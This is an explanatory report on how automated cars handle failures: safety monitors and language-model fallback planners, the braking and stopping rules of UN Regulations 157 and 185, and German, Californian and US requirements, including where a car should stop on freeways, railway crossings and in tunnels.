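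The main objection to all these monitors is that the most dangerous errors may not look unusual. If the software confidently mistakes one familiar object for another, the resulting description looks ordinary. Text-based monitors are especially vulnerable to this problem because their only input is the object detector's output. In the CARLA tests, the team gave these monitors correct object lists because the real object detector had trouble with simulated images and sometimes described ordinary stop signs as "images of stop signs".

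Monitoring the driving model's own uncertainty has the same weakness. In the *AutoAgent0* tests, one such monitor slowed the car only after three uncertain readings in a row. In one scene the uncertainty ended before the third reading, and the car hit a pedestrian. AutoAgent0 avoided the collision because it checked the path against a separate description of the scene, regardless of how confident the driving model was.

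The best reply is therefore to use independent evidence, but this helps only as far as the second source is correct. When the team replaced AutoAgent0's perception with perfect information from the simulator, the success rate rose from 83 to 90 per cent, so errors in the separate description still caused a good part of the remaining failures. A monitor also cannot respond to a hazard that none of its inputs capture.

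### Alarms that bring back needless stops

A monitor that raises many alarms can itself cause unnecessary braking. *AutoAgent0* tested six other safety layers around the same driving model, and all six reduced the share of successful routes. The uncertainty monitor reduced it from 64 to 46 per cent, and an adapted version of AESOP reduced it to 49 per cent. The paper suggests that AESOP intervened so often that the car could not make progress. These results are weak evidence against the original AESOP, because competitors adapted it and used different models, but they show that adding a monitor can make a system worse.

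The pass mark for AutoAgent0's checker shows the same trade-off. The team tried six values on 34 routes:

| Pass mark | Successful routes | Collisions | Routes that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.40 | 29 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.43 | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.45 | 28 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 26 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.84 | 22 | 0 | 12 |

The strictest checker prevents every collision but leaves a third of the cars stuck. The most lenient settings do badly on collisions. The numbers are too small to identify a best value between these extremes, as 0.45 led to more collisions than 0.43 for no obvious reason.

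Supporters of these systems reply that an alarm does not have to make the car stop. In AESOP, an alarm slows the car while the larger model decides what to do, and many alarms should require nothing more. Sinha and colleagues also suggest that the system could learn from harmless alarms, so that the same object does not trigger another. In a fleet, sharing what one car learned could prevent false alarms in the others, but it would also spread the mistake if the larger model had wrongly judged a real danger harmless.

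Alarms can also overload the system that handles them. If the larger model runs on remote servers, a citywide power cut could make hundreds of cars query it at once, much as Waymo's cars did with their human assistants. AESOP's guarantee covers only answers that arrive within the assumed time, and its designers don't specify what the vehicle should do if an answer is late. Running the model in the car avoids the network, but the smaller model that the *AutoAgent0* team ran on its own hardware took about nine seconds per answer. The robot system doesn't have to wait, because its filter runs on board in 14 milliseconds and the robot continues with the filter alone if the learned ranking is late.

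### When the model chooses the wrong fallback

A language model can also misjudge the scene. In one AutoAgent0 test, a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, repeatedly misread the movement of a vehicle that was blocking the road. The automated car switched between creeping and swerving, had a collision and ran out of time. Across all routes, Qwen3.5-9B caused 21 collisions per 100 routes, compared with 14.5 for Opus 5 and 12.5 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When the system picked manoeuvres at random, it had about four times as many collisions as when it only braked, and completed slightly fewer routes.

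Designers reply that the model should choose only among options that other software has checked. The robot trials support this, since adding such a filter to the ranking cut collisions from 9 to 3 per cent. Zhong and colleagues argue that heavily penalising dangerous actions would not give the same protection, because a model that badly underestimates a risk can still rank the dangerous action first.

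However, a filter can only apply the rules it contains to the scene data it receives. Cruise's car had lost track of the pedestrian underneath it, so a filter working from the same data could have approved the pull-over. A collision rule would also not stop a car at a flooded road if the obstacle map showed the water as a flat, empty surface. The language model might recognise either danger from the camera image, but that would help only if the system queried it before the car moved and let it veto a path the filter had approved.

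Feedback on failed manoeuvres also helps the model correct itself. With the same limit of three attempts, AutoAgent0 succeeded on 83 per cent of routes when the model received the checker's explanation of why a manoeuvre had failed, compared with 77 per cent when it simply tried again. But it had slightly more collisions with the explanations, 14.5 per 100 routes against 12.5.

The first action also matters. GPT-6 Astra also misjudged the vehicle blocking the road, but it began by braking and waiting, which gave it time to detect that the vehicle was not moving. It then passed safely on the right. A car on a quiet street can start with an action that is easy to reverse, but on a motorway, waiting in the lane may itself cause a crash, so the car may have to commit to a fallback before it has interpreted the scene.

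## What the rules require of a minimal risk manoeuvre

A car that has to commit to a fallback may also have to carry it out within legal limits. Some of the most exact limits are in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 feature for roads that pedestrians and cyclists may not use and where a barrier separates the two directions of traffic. The original version of the regulation limited cars to 60 km/h, but amendments in force since January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h.

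### Ten seconds for the driver

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when it meets heavier rain than its system can handle. If the driver does not respond, the regulation sets this timetable:

| Time after detection | What the system does |
|---|---|
| At once | Asks the driver to take over, with a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and turns off entertainment on the car's screens |
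| By 4 seconds | Makes the warning stronger and includes a vibration or jolt |
| From 10 seconds | Starts the minimal risk manoeuvre and switches on the hazard lights |
| From 13 seconds | May start a lane change towards a safer stopping place |

If the car keeps its speed for the ten seconds, it covers 300 metres. It then needs at least another 112 metres to stop, because the system must aim to slow at no more than 4 metres per second squared. For an event known in advance, such as the driver's motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it, which in this example is at least 412 metres before the exit.

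The regulation allows exceptions. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power, the system may start the manoeuvre immediately and brake harder. It may also brake harder briefly to alert the driver, and change lane sooner if the hard shoulder is about to end.

Most following drivers can cope when the car ahead brakes at 4 metres per second squared. A driver 30 metres behind at the same speed, who takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, would still avoid a collision, though by less than a metre. The greater danger comes after the car has stopped, when other drivers approach it at motorway speed.

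Where the car stops matters at least as much as how it brakes. The regulation requires "the greatest minimisation of risk achievable under the given circumstances", and its examples of where to stop range from the hard shoulder to the car's own lane. A car approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, but if it cannot do so safely, it may stop in its current lane.

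Once the car has stopped, the system switches off and the hazard lights stay on. The car must not move again without manual input. This prevents it from setting off with a sleeping driver, but it also means that the car cannot clear the way for an ambulance unless someone moves it. Before the stop, the system has to respond to emergency vehicles and may leave the lane to help form a corridor for them.

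### New UN rules for driverless cars

A driverless car has no driver it can ask to take over, and no one on board to restart it. In June 2026, a UN forum approved global rules that cover both driverless and Level 3 cars. The rules consist of two texts, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Their technical content is similar, but their legal effects differ.

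Each country that belongs to the agreement underlying the global regulation, including the United States and China, decides whether and how to put the regulation into national law, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Regulation No. 185 will bind the countries that apply it, and they will recognise one another's approvals, but it is not yet in force. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

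According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, the rules distinguish features that rely on a person to take over from those that do not. If there is no such person, or the person does not respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". This term is weaker than "minimal risk condition", because a mitigated risk can still be high.

The new rules are also less specific than Regulation No. 157 about how to stop. According to proposed guidance described by GlobalAutoRegs, the requirements cover when a car must reach a minimal risk condition, but not how it gets there or what the end state is. Under the guidance, the car should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. Examples include stopping in lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking space.

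In April 2026 SAE International objected to wording that implied a lower standard for features without a fallback user. Under its proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), features with and without a fallback user must both aim for a safe place where traffic rules allow the car to stop. Days later, another proposal recommended postponing an explanation of how the two types differ until the next phase of work (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026).

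### Arguing that a fallback is safe

The UN rules rely mainly on a safety case rather than fixed tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. The manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An authority or assessor reviews the argument and audits how the company manages safety.

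For a fallback, the manufacturer might claim that at least 99 per cent of its cars' emergency stops end outside the traffic lanes. To support this claim with 95 per cent confidence, it would need about 300 independent trials with no stops in a lane. The trials would also have to represent the failures and roads the cars will meet, because 300 stops on a dry motorway with a wide shoulder would provide little evidence of how the cars would stop on a narrow bridge in fog.

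A safety case can cover situations that no standard test includes, but it also lets a company choose favourable claims and evidence. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, told NHTSA that without independent assessment, a safety case could become a documentation exercise. It also said that comparison with a competent human driver needs objective criteria, because otherwise neither the manufacturer nor the regulator can tell whether a car passes.

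After approval, manufacturers must monitor their cars in service, notify authorities quickly of critical events, and report on wider trends at intervals. One reportable event is a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when necessary. However, SAE International pointed out in another April 2026 proposal, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, that this item does not cover a car that reaches the condition in an unsafe place or conflicts with other traffic on the way.

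This is a serious gap because stopping across the exit of a fire station, if the software intended the stop, does not count as a failure under that item. If nobody is hurt, the authority may learn of the stop only from the fire service.

### What each kind of stop demands of the car

ISO 23793 is an international standard for minimal risk manoeuvres. Its first part covers the straight stop and the in-lane stop. A more demanding class of manoeuvre takes the car out of the traffic lane. Each more demanding type of manoeuvre leaves the car in a better place but requires more of its equipment to be working.

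| Manoeuvre | What the car must be able to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Brake and keep its heading | Leaves the lane on a bend |
| In-lane stop | Brake, steer and locate its lane | Blocks the lane |
| Stop outside the lane | All of this, plus find a free space and check traffic beside and behind it | Needs the most time, space and working sensors |

A straight stop may be the only option if the car can no longer steer or detect its lane. It has the same result as an in-lane stop only on a straight road. A car braking at 4 metres per second squared from 20 metres per second takes 50 metres to stop. If it does this in a straight line on a bend with a radius of 500 metres, it ends up 2.5 metres to one side of its intended path, with most of its width outside the lane. BSI Flex 1886, a British standard for remotely operated vehicles quoted by Brettin and colleagues, calls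 a straight stop "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios".

A car needs a good view to the rear to leave its lane. Under Regulation No. 157, a car that changes lane during a minimal risk manoeuvre should aim not to make an approaching vehicle brake at more than 3.7 metres per second squared. If the system detects no vehicle, it must assume that one is just beyond the range of its sensors. On a road with a 130 km/h limit, it must assume that this vehicle is travelling at 160 km/h. A car that has slowed to 20 metres per second therefore needs about 90 metres of clear road behind it to move into a slower lane. If it has lost its rear sensors, it may have to stop in its own lane even if the shoulder to its right is empty.

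### Germany and California

Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, a car performing a minimal risk manoeuvre must stop in the safest possible place and switch on its hazard lights, to give the greatest possible safety to passengers, other road users and third parties. Brettin and colleagues report that the car must do this by itself when it reaches a system limit or the edge of its approved operating area, or when a fault impairs its driving.

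German law also requires a remote technical supervisor to contact the passengers immediately when a car makes such a stop, and to take the measures needed to protect traffic. A related ordinance requires a remote operator to assess the situation afterwards. If a car blocked a lane while its request for help went unanswered, the company would therefore have a problem under German law.

Another German rule requires a driverless car to bring itself to a minimal risk condition if it loses its radio link. This rule would not have prevented the stoppage in Wuhan and could cause a similar one, because a whole fleet would have to stop at about the same time after a regional network failure. The requirement to stop in the safest possible place reduces the danger only if there are enough such places and the cars can reach them without the network.

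California has put more emphasis on contact between companies and emergency services. Its driverless rules, as adopted in 2018, required a communication link with a remote operator for driverless testing, and a plan that tells police and firefighters how to reach the operator and remove a car from the road. The rules described a minimal risk condition only as a low-risk operating condition that the car resorts to when its system fails, and did not specify where the car should stop.

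A state law, Assembly Bill 1777, added duties from July 2026. Emergency officials can send a company the boundaries of an area, and within two minutes the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid that area. Police can also issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, not to the removal of the cars. The instruction should help with cars that can still drive, but a car that has stopped because of a fault may not be able to carry it out.

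Germany's definition gives investigators a clearer basis for judging whether a car stopped in the right place, while California's approach is more useful to a fire crew during an incident. The crew needs the road clear whether or not the car met the definition, so a good set of rules would include both. California can also restrict permits, as it did when it banned Waymo from freeways in November 2026.

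China suspended new permits after the Wuhan stoppage and is preparing national rules based on the draft UN text. Its representative told a UN working party in January that the national rules would contain additional and more detailed provisions, according to the record reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs.

### The US federal position

No US federal standard sets conditions for a minimal risk manoeuvre. Inside Global Tech reported in May 2026 that no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force. The guidance NHTSA began drafting in July is voluntary. The federal standard for emergency braking includes tests for false activation, but there is no equivalent test of where a driverless car stops.

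Manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly intervenes through investigations and recalls once the vehicles are on the road. The UN's global regulation could change this. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), published in January, says that each country in the agreement is expected to start a process to adopt all or part of the regulation. A country that finds it cannot do so has to explain why in writing. NHTSA asked for comments on the draft's technical merit, compatibility with US standards and effect on innovation, but did not commit to adopting it.

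NHTSA has asked for approval to continue its crash-reporting programme for three more years, with changes intended to reduce the burden on companies (NHTSA). Consumer Reports wants the reports to state whether the system started a minimal risk manoeuvre and whether remote staff were involved, and it wants companies to report the miles their cars drive. With this information, a regulator could calculate how often each fleet stops in traffic and compare the risk of those stops between companies.

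### Three bad places to stop

The definitions differ most when there is no good place to stop nearby. SAE International's definition requires a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Germany's requires a stop in the safest possible place, and Regulation No. 157's requires the lowest risk achievable in the circumstances.

Stopping in a live freeway lane can satisfy all three definitions, because a car that has lost its steering may have nowhere else to go. Suppose 750 vehicles approach the stopped car in the half hour before a recovery truck arrives, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of hitting it. The total risk of a collision is about 0.75 per cent. If the car could instead have crawled to the next exit with a 0.1 per cent chance of a crash, stopping in the lane would have failed two of the definitions, but it would still have met SAE International's, provided it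 was safer than driving on as before.

A car can be stopped and stable on a railway crossing, with its parking brake on and its hazard lights flashing, and still be in the path of a train. A train travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 0.7 metres per second squared needs more than 600 metres to stop. The car's position could match the end state in the UN guidance, but it could not reasonably be called a "safe place". The car needs a rule that applies before it reaches the tracks. If it is travelling at 10 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 12.5 metres to stop. If a fault appears further away than that, the car should stop before the crossing. If the fault appears later, the car should normally continue until its rear is clear of the tracks, because even a car without engine power can usually roll that far.

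A tunnel is harder because the right response depends on the fault. There may be no shoulder, the radio link may be weak, and a stopped car can trap others behind it in a fire. If the car has lost only its connection, it should usually drive out. If its battery is on fire, driving on may bring it closer to the exit or leave it burning deeper inside the tunnel. A rule that requires a stop when the link fails would be dangerous in a tunnel unless it also lets the car select where to stop.

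Regulation No. 157 partly addresses tunnels that a system cannot handle. Because these tunnels are on the map, the system can treat the entrance as a planned event. At 80 km/h, it would have to ask the driver to take over at least 284 metres before the entrance, which leaves ten seconds for a response and 62 metres for braking. A driverless car would not need the ten seconds, but it could apply the same principle by checking before it enters that it has enough working equipment to get out again.

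### When the minimum is still too dangerous

Brettin and colleagues distinguish a minimal risk condition from a safe state, in which the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Suppose a car without working steering can stop in its lane with a 2 per cent risk of a serious crash, or roll on with a 5 per cent risk. Stopping is the minimal risk option, but if society accepts a risk of at most 0.1 per cent, neither option is acceptable.

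In a liability case, a manufacturer might argue that its car did the best it could with the equipment it had. Brettin and colleagues expect a court to ask whether a less risky alternative was possible, and the manufacturer could have provided one by fitting a separate system for the manoeuvre. Some options, such as fitting a backup steering motor or avoiding a road with no shoulder, are available only before the car needs to perform the manoeuvre.

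A rule that required every possible stop to be acceptable on its own would keep driverless cars out of most tunnels and off many bridges. Human drivers also break down in these places, and society tolerates it because it is rare. It would be fairer to multiply the risk of each stop by how often it happens. If a stop in a freeway lane carries a 0.75 per cent risk of a crash, stopping once every 100,000 kilometres leads to about one crash every 13 million kilometres, while stopping once every 10 million kilometres leads to about one every 1.3 billion.

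Regulation No. 157 requires the manoeuvre to have the lowest achievable risk and the whole system to be free of unreasonable risk. The draft global regulation includes a similar requirement for the whole system. A manufacturer therefore cannot defend a system that often stops in dangerous places merely by showing that each stop was the best available. Neither text gives a number for unreasonable risk, so a regulator has to judge how many such stops are too many.

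### Remote driving only where the car can stop by itself

Brettin and colleagues apply this distinction to remote operation in their 2026 proposal. If the connection fails while an operator is guiding a car through roadworks, the car has to fall back on the system that needed the operator's help, which they describe as close to a paradox.

One proposed solution is a separate operational design domain (ODD) for remote operation. It includes every place and condition in which the vehicle can reach an adequate minimal risk condition without the remote connection. This area can extend beyond the ODD of the automated driving system, because stopping safely is a narrower task than driving. For example, a car might be able to find a free space and stop between cones even if it cannot work out which way the temporary lanes lead.

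As the car approaches the edge of this wider area, it can return control to its automated driving system, if that system can drive there, or start the minimal risk manoeuvre while it still can. The danger is that neither the remote operator nor the monitoring system detects the edge. The researchers also consider deliberately leaving the area when that may be less risky than staying, for example to rescue people in a natural disaster.

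The main benefit is that safety no longer depends on a perfect mobile connection, which companies cannot guarantee because they do not control the network. Other proposals measure signal strength and allow remote driving only where coverage is good. Under this proposal, a weak signal interrupts more trips but should not leave a moving car without a safe response. Companies can still use coverage maps to reduce interruptions.

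The proposal is a concept illustrated with an example, so its practicality depends on whether engineers can build the stopping system. The researchers prefer a dedicated system, whereas ISO 23793-1 makes the manoeuvre a function of the automated driving system. Sharing equipment is cheaper, but one fault could then disable both normal driving and the fallback. A dedicated system avoids some of these common-cause failures, but it still has to recognise people, barriers and traffic in places that the main system found too difficult.

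Existing rules only partly cover the minimal risk manoeuvre. BSI Flex 1886 calls for enough onboard self-driving ability to carry out the manoeuvre when communication fails. Germany's new regulation on remotely driven vehicles requires a function for the manoeuvre and an approved operating area that takes network coverage into account, but does not specify in detail how the function must work.

Approval would also have to account for common-cause failures. Stopping in lane on a quiet street may be adequate for one remotely driven van but not for 50 that lose the network at once, so the permitted area may have to shrink as the fleet grows.
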